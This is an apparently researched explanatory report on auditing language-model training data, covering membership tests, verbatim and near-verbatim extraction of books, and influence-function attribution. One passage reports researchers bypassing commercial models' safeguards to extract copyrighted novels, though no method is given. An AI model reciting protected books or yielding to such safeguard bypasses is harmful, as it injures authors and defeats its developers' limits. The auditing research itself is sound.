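Matching the texts more carefully brings other difficulties. An auditor could compare items from just before a model's cutoff date with items from just after it. But the stated date may be wrong, or the developer may have copied the relevant website a year earlier, in which case none of the suspected items would be in the training data. Another proposal is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But final versions tend to be better written, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have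 called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, since Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne.

### Using strings chosen at random

The same paper offers a way out, which is to let chance decide what the item says. A publisher draws a random string, a canary, from a large set of possible strings and hides it in a web page before anyone collects the page. Later, the auditor ranks every string in the set by the model's loss. If the publisher's string comes out among the *k* lowest of *N* possible strings, the auditor reports it as present. Then

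false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

For any model, at most *k* of the *N* possible strings can rank in the top *k*. If the model had no connection with the publisher's draw, the chance that the drawn string is one of them is therefore at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 possible strings, a top-ten rank for the drawn string is evidence at the 1% level. The auditor does not need to retrain the model or know what is in the corpus.

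The proof assumes that the draw was uniform and that the string did not influence other text in the corpus. A meaningless string in a page's hidden code probably satisfies the second assumption, because nobody will discuss it. The proof establishes the presence of the string and, by implication, of some copy of the page around it. It would not show whether the developer took the page from the publisher's original site or from a pirate copy. Canaries also cannot be used to test models that already exist, and a developer can filter out strings that look random.

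Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require planning ahead. Code and forum posts already contain random strings, such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. For each real string in a suspect dataset, the researchers generated 127 new ones in the same format and ranked all 128 by the model's scores. If the model never trained on the dataset, the real string should be equally likely to have any rank. A statistical test on 100 such rankings checks whether they depart from that pattern.

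This is a form of dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once. It can work even when tests on single items nearly fail. Across the full training set of Pythia 12B, an open model, no individual method separated real strings from generated ones with an AUC above 0.59. The combined test gave p-values of 0.0031 or less for every training subset the researchers tried, on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the data was absent.) None of the seven tests on held-out data gave a false positive at the 1% level. Seven tests are too few to confirm a 1% false positive rate, so the main reason to trust that rate is the randomness of the strings.

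That assurance depends on copying the format exactly. When the researchers generated strings with the wrong capitalization, absent datasets also looked present. Another weakness, which hidden canaries mostly avoid, is that people copy hashes and wallet addresses from page to page, so if a suspect dataset lists well-known addresses, the model may have learned them somewhere else.

### Tests based on order

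Randomness can also come from the order of the data. If the questions in a benchmark could equally well stand in any order, a model that never trained on the benchmark file should be no more likely to favor the published order than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) tests this by comparing the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled orders. If the published order has a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1 in 100. The test is invalid if someone sorted the questions by difficulty or topic, since a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on the file. It can also miss training on the benchmark if the developer shuffled the questions first.

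*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of an entire training run to test whether one model was built on another. Models retain recent training text slightly better than older text, so a model built on another should assign higher probabilities to texts that came late in the original run. The researchers computed the correlation between each text's probability and its position in the training order for over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. For an independently trained model, the correlation was close to zero.

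The order test assumes that the original developer shuffled the training data and can supply the order. It tests where a model came from, so it can't show on its own whether a particular document was in the training data. But combined with a reliable training log, it could settle that question indirectly. If the log shows that the original model trained on the manual, and the order test shows that a second model derives from the first, then the manual was in the second model's training history too.

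### Documents, collections and causal corrections

Many audits concern ordinary text that nobody randomized. For these, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* uses a set of documents known to be absent. It divides each document into passages, scores them and combines the scores in a way that lets a few revealing passages count heavily. It then ranks the suspect document among the known non-members:

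p = (1 + number of non-members that score at least as high) / (number of non-members + 1)

The p-value is valid if, when the suspect document is absent from the training data, it is exchangeable with the comparison documents, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of their scores. If the actual distribution differs from an exchangeable one by δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the false positive rate can rise by up to δ. With a δ of 0.05, a test at the 1% level could have a false positive rate of 6%. An auditor of a commercial model has no direct way to measure δ. The method also needs some documents known to be in or out of the training data to learn how to weigh the evidence, and the developer might have to supply them.

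For scientific papers in Pythia's training data, the test's true positive rate was 15.6% at a false positive rate of 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a paper was in the training data by 15.6. A prior chance of 1% rises to about 14%, which is much better than 2.4% but still far from proof. Results were clearer for collections. When half of a collection's papers were members, the test detected about 75% of collections with 30 papers and all of those with 100. In the same collections, it identified fewer than 10% of the members when the expected share of false identifications was limited to 10%. A scholarly publisher could therefore have strong evidence that a model was trained on its journals without being able to say which articles were used.

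The same method worked much better on fine-tuning data. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for two epochs on medical questions and answers, it detected 53% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. When half the records in a collection were members, it identified about 75% of those members. The method is meant to keep non-members to at most 10% of the records it flags, but it exceeded that limit in collections with few members when the comparison set contained too many long answers.

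Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, explain such errors by treating inclusion in the training data as a medical treatment and the test score as the outcome. They distinguish three designs:

- **Many training runs, with one item randomly included or left out each time**, work like a randomized trial. The usual error rates then have a causal meaning.
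- **One run with many randomly included items** is also randomized, but every item affects the single model that scores all the others. The estimates are reliable only if no one item changes the model much.
- **No new runs**, the usual position of an outside auditor, amounts to an observational study. The auditor has to assume that all relevant differences between members and non-members are measurable, and that every kind of text could have ended up in either group.

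Cebere and colleagues apply the third design to privacy audits. They estimate each text's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given only its features, and then discount correct guesses that the features would have allowed without the model. In tests with image models and a small GPT-2 model, ignoring the differences between members and non-members could produce false findings of leakage. The corrected audits remained valid and could still detect some leakage if the two groups overlapped enough. In their example of books from before 2020 and after 2023, the dates do not overlap. If the date matters to the score, no correction can separate its effect from that of training.

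These causal methods partly address the objection about false positives by estimating how often a test errs across a population of texts. They don't give the error rate for a particular book, because the auditor still sees only one of the two outcomes, either with that book in the training data or without it.

### Training that a loss test can miss

A negative result can be wrong because some training leaves almost no trace in the loss. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the written solutions. After two epochs, a simple loss test separated the problems used in training from similar unused ones with an AUC of 0.908. In reinforcement learning, the model produced its own solutions and received a reward mainly for a correct final answer.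 The AUC was then 0.494, no better than guessing.

The reinforcement learning had still affected the model's behavior. Before training, the model solved 14.1% of the problems later used in training and 13.2% of the others. Afterward, it solved 17.0% of the first group and 8.8% of the second. Each group had only 64 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the final gap of 8.2 points runs from 0.8 to 15.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

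The loss test failed because it scored the written solutions, which were not in the training data. The reinforcement learning used only the problems and their final answers. An auditor who tests for the wrong part of an item can correctly find that part absent and then wrongly conclude that the whole item was absent. For models trained with reinforcement learning, a low membership score on a benchmark's solutions is therefore poor evidence that the developer kept the benchmark's questions out of training.

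## Measuring what a model has memorized

A membership test can show that a developer trained a model on a text without showing how much of the text the model retained. Researchers measure retention either by trying to extract the text from one finished model or by comparing models trained with the text to models trained without it.

### The 50-token test

The usual extraction test uses 100 consecutive tokens from a training document. The auditor gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, the suffix. The model picks the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), so the same prefix always gives the same continuation and one attempt is enough. Developers often publish the share of passages that pass this test when they release a model. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the share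 rises with the size of the model, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prefix. Doubling any of these adds a roughly constant amount to the share. In the paper's own replications on other models, the effect of size held up well, but the effect of copies was less regular.

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model has memorized well. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. The model's top choice matched the training text for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranked second, so the greedy continuation took a different one and never returned to the text. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability. With that method, the same model produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

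Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a probability instead of a pass or fail. Let *q* be the probability that the model produces the whole suffix in one attempt, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute *q* by running the model over the passage once. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

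P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

and the number of attempts needed to reach a chance of P is

*n* ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − *q*)

If *q* is one in 100,000 and the auditor wants a 90% chance of success, *n* is log(0.1) / log(0.99999), or about 230,000 attempts. The likelihood ratio attack detected 713 members, and the easiest to extract was about this hard.

If the average loss over the 50 tokens is ℓ, the probability of extracting them is *q* = e^(−50ℓ), so a small change in loss greatly changes the probability of extraction.

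| Average loss per token | Chance of producing all 50 tokens | Attempts for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 16.2% | 14 |
| 0.14 | 0.1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.23 | 1 in 100,000 | About 230,000 |
| 0.97 | 10⁻²¹ | About 2.3 × 10²¹ |

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy test extracted 1.3% of the passages, while 9.04% would come out with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. If the auditor counts only passages that are almost certain to appear (P of 99.9%), it takes about 169 attempts per passage for the smaller model's extraction rate to reach the greedy test's 1.3%.

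The choice of test can change which of two models appears to have memorized more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but a lower probabilistic rate for every number of attempts.

The right values of *n* and P depend on the harm. Someone trying to steal a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in thousands of attempts may be enough. The same success rate for a stock phrase would not be a concern.

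An exact match is also a strict standard, since a model could reproduce a page of the virus manual with one comma missing and fail the test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) accepts any continuation within five token edits of the original. There are too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, because replacing just two of the 50 tokens allows more than a trillion versions. The method instead keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough. This gives a minimum for the true probability and takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, while estimating the probability reliably by sampling can take about 100,000.

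Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of producing the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* and at least a 72% chance of producing something very close. The greedy exact test extracted 0.61% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data. Counting near matches, and every passage with at least a 0.1% chance of appearing, raised the figure to 2.57%. Many of the differences between the near matches and the original text are trivial, such as a space after a dash.

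### Comparing models trained with and without the item

Extraction starts from the finished model and doesn't measure what that model would have produced without the item. Counterfactual memorization, the influence of an item on itself, does. In terms of loss,

mem(*x*) = E[ loss on *x* | trained without *x* ] − E[ loss on *x* | trained with *x* ]

where each average covers many models trained on random subsets of the data. Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to filter out "common" memorization, such as general knowledge. A model can learn a famous date from thousands of pages, so leaving out one of them changes little. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the texts with high scores in their experiments were mostly unconventional, such as text in capital letters, tables, lists and multilingual pages.

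The two measures can disagree sharply. In the 1,000 models that Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned, including a record with near-copies lowered the loss on that record only about a third as much as including a unique record lowered its loss. Yet the models' answers overlapped with the true answers about five times as much for records with near-copies as for unique records.

The design of the experiment explains the smaller effect on loss. Each record with near-copies came in five versions, and each version had a 50% chance of being in any given model's training data. When one version was left out, the chance that at least one of the other four was included was 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. On average, the models "without" the record had trained on two near-copies of it, and the models "with" it had trained on three versions. The measure therefore captured the effect of one more version, which is small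 when the model has already trained on two others, whereas all the versions together make extraction easier.

Unique records show the opposite pattern, with a large effect on loss and little reproduction. Their loss falls by an average of 1.41 per token, which would multiply *q* by about 10³⁰ for a 50-token passage. But if the loss falls from 3.0 to 1.59, *q* only rises from roughly 10⁻⁶⁵ to 10⁻³⁵, which is still too small for anyone ever to see the model produce the passage.

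Meeus and colleagues suggest looking at how every training item affects the loss on the item being audited. For unique records, the most influential item (normally the record itself) had 9.1 times the effect of the second most influential, compared with only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. A low ratio can therefore reveal near-copies, including ones that nobody planted. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, they found an image whose effect on its own loss was 0.6680, while a near-identical image had an effect of 0.6681 on the same loss. An auditor who finds such a group can treat it as a single item and leave all of it out.

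The right measure depends on the complaint. A publisher who wants to know whether users can obtain its text needs an extraction test, because it doesn't matter to those users which copy the model learned from. A hospital that wants to know whether one patient's file affected the model needs the counterfactual comparison. If the corpus holds several near-copies of a text, reporting only the counterfactual result could mislead a regulator who is worried that the model recites the text, because removing one copy may change little.

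### Books in open-weight models

The counterfactual comparison takes too much computation to use on large models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models were orders of magnitude smaller than GPT-3. Studies of whether large models have memorized whole books therefore rely on extraction.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they tested a 50-token prefix and the 50-token suffix that followed it. They counted a suffix as extracted if *q* was at least 0.1%. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

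Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, yet its coverage of the first Harry Potter novel was 96.3%. It had also memorized effectively all of *1984*. The next table shows coverage at stricter thresholds for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books.

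| Model | Book | *q* at least 1% | *q* at least 10% | *q* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

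Both books were in the training data of all three models, so presence alone is a very poor guide to memorization. Memorization also depends on the model's size and how its developer trained it. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other developers, although nobody outside those companies knows whether they trained on the whole book.

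The coverage test supplies 50 tokens of the real text every time, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone could use the model to read the book. To test this with *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. They stress that this is an extreme case, but it still disproves the claim that models hold only abstract patterns, at least for this model and this book.

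### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold its weights and often its token probabilities, and train it not to recite copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave the model a short opening from each book and repeatedly asked it to continue. For some models, they first had to bypass safeguards. They counted only near-verbatim runs of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The results for the first Harry Potter novel follow.

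| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Most trials with other books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception, reproducing at least 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright.

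The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly reflects that refusal. The 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words. Further runs from other starting points produced different memorized text.

These figures describe systems from the middle of 2025. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December, when the 90-day disclosure period ended. In the Llama family, newer models generally memorized more of particular books than older models in the same size class. Changes to the training data or safeguards could raise or lower the result, so each new model needs its own test.

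### Ruling out guesses and common text

A match is evidence of memorization only if the model would have been unlikely to produce it anyway. A dispute from 2026 shows how much depends on this. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced text from copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other material. Cooper objects to its headline figures, which put coverage as high as 85–90%, for three reasons:

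- **The matches are too short.** Any run of five words counted, even a phrase such as "two cups on the table". In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the study reported coverage of 20–51% although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.
- **The prompts may have supplied the words.** Each prompt included a detailed summary of the passage. The study removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from names and phrases scattered through the summary.
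- **There was no test on books the models had never seen.** Without one, nobody can tell how much coverage the method would report for a book that the model could not have memorized.

Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but objects to adding them to thousands of very short matches and calling the total memorization.

The missing test is a negative control, which applies the same procedure to text that was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues ran one with emails from a spam collection. Of these unseen emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of being generated within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. But spam differs from office correspondence, so the rates might have differed even without any memorization.

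In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues matched the groups more closely. They gave OLMo 2 32B 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the false positive rate based on the later articles was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from text that turned out to be in the training data.

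For a single book, the researchers look for a later book by the same author, published after the model's cutoff. The highest *q* that any passage of the later book reaches becomes the threshold for the earlier one. This comparison substitutes for training a model without the earlier book, which would be too expensive. The researchers must first remove passages from the later book that the model is likely to have seen elsewhere. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen before.

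For Llama 3.1 70B, this method gave thresholds from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or average losses of about 1.2 to 1.0 per token. Each threshold is the highest score in one control book, so it has no measured false positive rate. Some books also have no good control. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an auditor would have to use other mysteries and make a weaker claim.

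Common text causes a different error, because the model may have memorized a passage from somewhere other than the book. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They still found four small memorized areas in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines widely quoted online. An auditor trying to infer whether a book was in the corpus should therefore discard famous quotations, copyright notices and other widely copied text. Near-copies also explain many cases in which models completed text even though researchers had filtered out its exact copies.

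### Ruling out retrieval from the web

A commercial chatbot with a search tool can copy a page it has just found, which an open-weight model running offline can't do. When testing a commercial service, the auditor should switch off search and file access and record everything that enters the model's context, including text the service adds itself.

A book published after a model's training ended can also serve as a check, because a model that recites it must be getting the text from somewhere other than its training data. Ahmed and colleagues tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published digitally on July 31, 2025, and the procedure failed at the first step on all four models. This failure supports their other results, but it would rule out web retrieval only if a search tool could have found the novel's full text.

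Retrieved text can also distort a measurement even when it does not contain the passage. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compared results with and without retrieved text before the prefix. With short prefixes, the added text could noticeably change the probability of the suffix. The difference shrank as the prefix grew from 32 tokens to 64 and 128. An auditor who cannot control the whole context should therefore prefer longer prefixes.

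### What a failed extraction leaves open

If a model fails to produce a text, the developer may have left the text out of the corpus, or the model may have trained on it and retained little. The model may also have memorized the text but have too low a probability *q* of producing it for any realistic number of attempts to succeed. Using the thresholds from matched books, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of the book would have a 95% chance of coming out verbatim, or 18.7% if near matches count. For a passage with a *q* of 10⁻²¹, reaching a 95% chance at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers therefore propose using "extractable memorization" only for text that exceeds the matched threshold and also comes out within a stated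 budget.

A different prompt might also extract text that the first one missed. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, so an auditor who stopped at 50 tokens would have missed most of what the model had memorized of that novel. The gains eventually level off, and for many books longer prefixes barely increase coverage.

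A failed test is still useful if the auditor reports it as an upper limit on *q*, the probability that a single attempt produces the passage. If the passage doesn't appear in *n* independent attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand failures, that limit is about 0.3% for the passage, prefix and sampling settings tested. If the model refused to answer, the result partly reflects the safeguard and may reveal little about the weights.

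Even a very low limit would not rule out that a text influenced the model without being reproduced, which is the main safety concern with the virus manual. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1 and recovered 0% of the book by their measure, but the model wrote scenes with the novel's characters and a plot much like the original, in different words. The researchers were right not to count this as extraction, but a model could paraphrase laboratory instructions in the same way.

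## Estimating which training data caused a behavior

The reference test for whether the virus manual improved a model's answers is to retrain the model without the manual and compare the answers. Researchers judge faster methods against this test. Extraction and membership tests don't measure this effect.

### Retraining without the data

Leave-one-out retraining removes one item, repeats the training and measures the change in behavior. This takes a lot of computation even on a very small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) trained GPT-2 small on only 1,024 text sequences and tested the removal of 50 of them, one at a time. Repeating every comparison with 50 random seeds required 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences would have required 51,250.

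Repeating the runs averages out chance differences, which the researchers reduced further by giving both models in each comparison the same starting weights and data order. Methods that avoid retraining are also sensitive to chance. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from three popular methods varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. It proposes defining influence by how easily someone could tell the outputs of models trained with the item from those of models trained without it, much as the likelihood ratio attack does for presence.

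More seeds will not help if several documents carry the same information. Suppose the corpus contains the manual and a duplicate of it from another website. These scores are invented:

| Training data | Troubleshooting score |
|---|---|
| Both documents | 53% |
| Only the manual | 52% |
| Only the duplicate | 52% |
| Neither | 41% |

Removing either document alone lowers the model's score by one point, but removing both lowers it by 12. An auditor who removes them one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters much. Removing documents one at a time can also overstate their effect. If two documents each held half of a procedure and the model needed both halves, removing either one would lower the score by the full 12 points, and adding the two effects would give 24.

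The auditor therefore has to work out which documents to test as a group. Nobody can test every combination, since even 20 documents can form more than a million groups. A search for near-duplicates would miss a textbook that teaches the same methods in other words.

### The influence function

Influence functions use one trained model to estimate the effect of removing training data. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and researchers have used them on neural networks since 2017. The auditor first expresses the behavior as the loss on a query *q*, such as the correct answer to a troubleshooting question. The method then uses gradients. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each of the model's weights increases.

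Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the full derivation, which has four steps:

1. Assume that training ended at the weights that minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples. At that point the examples' gradients cancel out.
2. Add the loss on the item *z* to the total once more, multiplied by a small number ε. Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the item's original share, which amounts to removing it.
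3. The minimum is now somewhere else, and the gradients must cancel there too. If the weights move by Δ, the average gradient changes by about *H*Δ, where the Hessian *H* is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves. The item adds ε∇L(*z*). Setting *H*Δ + ε∇L(*z*) to zero gives Δ = −ε*H*⁻¹∇L(*z*).
4. Put in ε = −1/*n*, and multiply the movement of the weights by the query's gradient to get the change in the query's loss.

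The result is

increase in the loss on *q* if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the item's gradient, which is the item's pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a distance, long in directions where the training loss is flat and short where it is steep. The query's gradient then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the query. A positive result means that the item supported the behavior.

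A model with a single weight θ makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose it always predicts the number θ, and its loss on an example *x* is (θ − *x*)²/2. Training sets θ to the average of the data. In this invented case there are ten training numbers with an average of 5, two of the numbers are 14, and the query is 8. At θ = 5, the gradient for a training example of 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, the gradient for the query is 5 − 8 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of removing one 14 is

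(1/10) × (−3) × 1 × (−9) = 2.7

Retraining on the other nine numbers moves θ to 4 and raises the loss on the query from 4.5 to 8, so the true effect is 3.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is too low because the method treats curves as straight lines and removing a tenth of the data is not a small change. With millions of examples, removing one would be much closer to the small change the formula assumes.

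When both copies are removed, the usual practice is to add their individual scores, which gives 5.4. Retraining without them moves θ to 2.75 and raises the loss by 9.3. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for the way examples act together. In this example, the term is half the square of the estimated movement of θ, or 1.8²/2 = 1.6, which raises the estimate to 7.0. The corrected scores tracked actual retraining substantially better than plain sums in all six of their tests, though the largest model was a small image classifier. They also point out that the plain sum overestimates the effect of adding near-duplicates to a corpus, because it counts the same benefit twice.

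### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. In the one-weight model, zero curvature would cause division by zero, and negative curvature would reverse the sign of the answer. A neural network's loss is flat in many directions and curves downward in some, and developers rarely train until it stops falling. The standard remedy is to alter the Hessian so that the calculation works, for example by adding a small constant to the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues note that earlier research found this remedy changes what the formula estimates, so that it no longer matches leave-one-out retraining.

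There is a partial defense that does without the assumption of a single minimum. Unrolled differentiation follows a small change in the item's weight through every step of the actual training run. For a model with one weight, let *r* be the accumulated effect on θ, *h* the curvature, *g* the item's average contribution to a step's gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Each step replaces *r* with

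(1 − η*h*) *r* + η*g*

Later training shrinks the item's earlier effect, while new uses of the item add to it. If *h* and *g* stay constant, *r* settles at *g*/*h*, which is the influence function's estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training. Unrolling tends to work better in experiments but needs far more computation. The proof may explain why influence functions often work in deep learning, but it does not guarantee a reliable estimate for a particular model that stopped training early.

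### The main approximations

The small models that Sindlinger and colleagues studied have on the order of 100 million weights, so the Hessian has about 10¹⁶ entries and is too large to store or invert. Most practical methods first compress each gradient into a much shorter list with random projections, which roughly preserve the similarity between gradients. These methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian.

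| Method | How it estimates influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim) | Compares the gradients of the query and the example, ignoring curvature | One gradient per example |
| TrackStar | Gives less weight to gradient directions that are common in the training data and queries | Another pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | Approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two smaller matrices | Another pass over the training data |
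| TracIn | Adds up gradient similarities over the steps that used the example | Gradients at many saved checkpoints |
| Unrolled differentiation | Follows a small change through the whole run | Curvature calculations at every step |
| Datamodels | Fit a regression to models trained on random subsets of the data | Hundreds of training runs or more |

Datamodels follow the definition of influence most closely. Researchers train many models on random parts of the corpus, record how each one behaves and fit a formula that predicts the behavior from which items were included. The same runs can be used to estimate the influence of every item. Meeus and colleagues did this for fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They trained 1,000 models on random halves of 1,500 records and estimated all 2.25 million pairwise influences. Some records lowered the loss on others by as much as 2, and some raised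 it.

The comparison can also be run in reverse, starting from the model's output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) takes a sentence that the model generated and trains one copy of the model to make it more likely and another to make it less likely. It then ranks the training texts by how much their losses differ between the two copies. The method assumes that if training on the output changes the model's loss on a text, training on the text had a matching effect on the output.

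### How researchers check attribution scores

One check, the linear datamodeling score, tests how well the items' scores predict the behavior of retrained models. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, add up the scores of the items in each subset, and measure how closely the order of the totals matches the order of the models' actual results. Because the subsets are random, the check tests causal effects, but it requires hundreds of training runs. Adding up scores also reintroduces the difficulty with duplicates.

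A second check is to remove the top-ranked data and retrain the model. Berdoz and colleagues did this for four sentences generated by a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature, removing the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages, at most 0.6% of the data. The retrained models' loss on the sentences was higher after removing passages chosen by the backward method than after removing those chosen by TrackStar or two search methods. Four sentences from one small model are not much evidence, but this is the right kind of test because it measures the effect of removing the passages, though only as a group.

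Removal tests take a lot of compute, so many studies instead test whether a method can retrieve documents that state a fact. If the model answers that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, a good method should rank documents about her birth near the top. But a document can state the fact without having taught it to the model, which might have learned it from hundreds of others. These studies usually compare influence methods with BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 often beats influence methods at retrieval, even though it doesn't use the model and would give the same ranking for a model trained on none of the documents. High retrieval scores are therefore evidence that a method finds relevant documents, but showing that those documents caused the answer requires separate evidence.

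In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) narrowed this gap by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. With one document per fact, TRAK, a method based on compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and the share found by a version of K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the queries, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

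Part of this decline may be unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document could give low scores to 50 documents that teach the same fact. But Yu and colleagues also identified a defect that can make an influence score low because the model learned a passage well. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if that token states the fact. Averaging over a long document reduces its contribution further.

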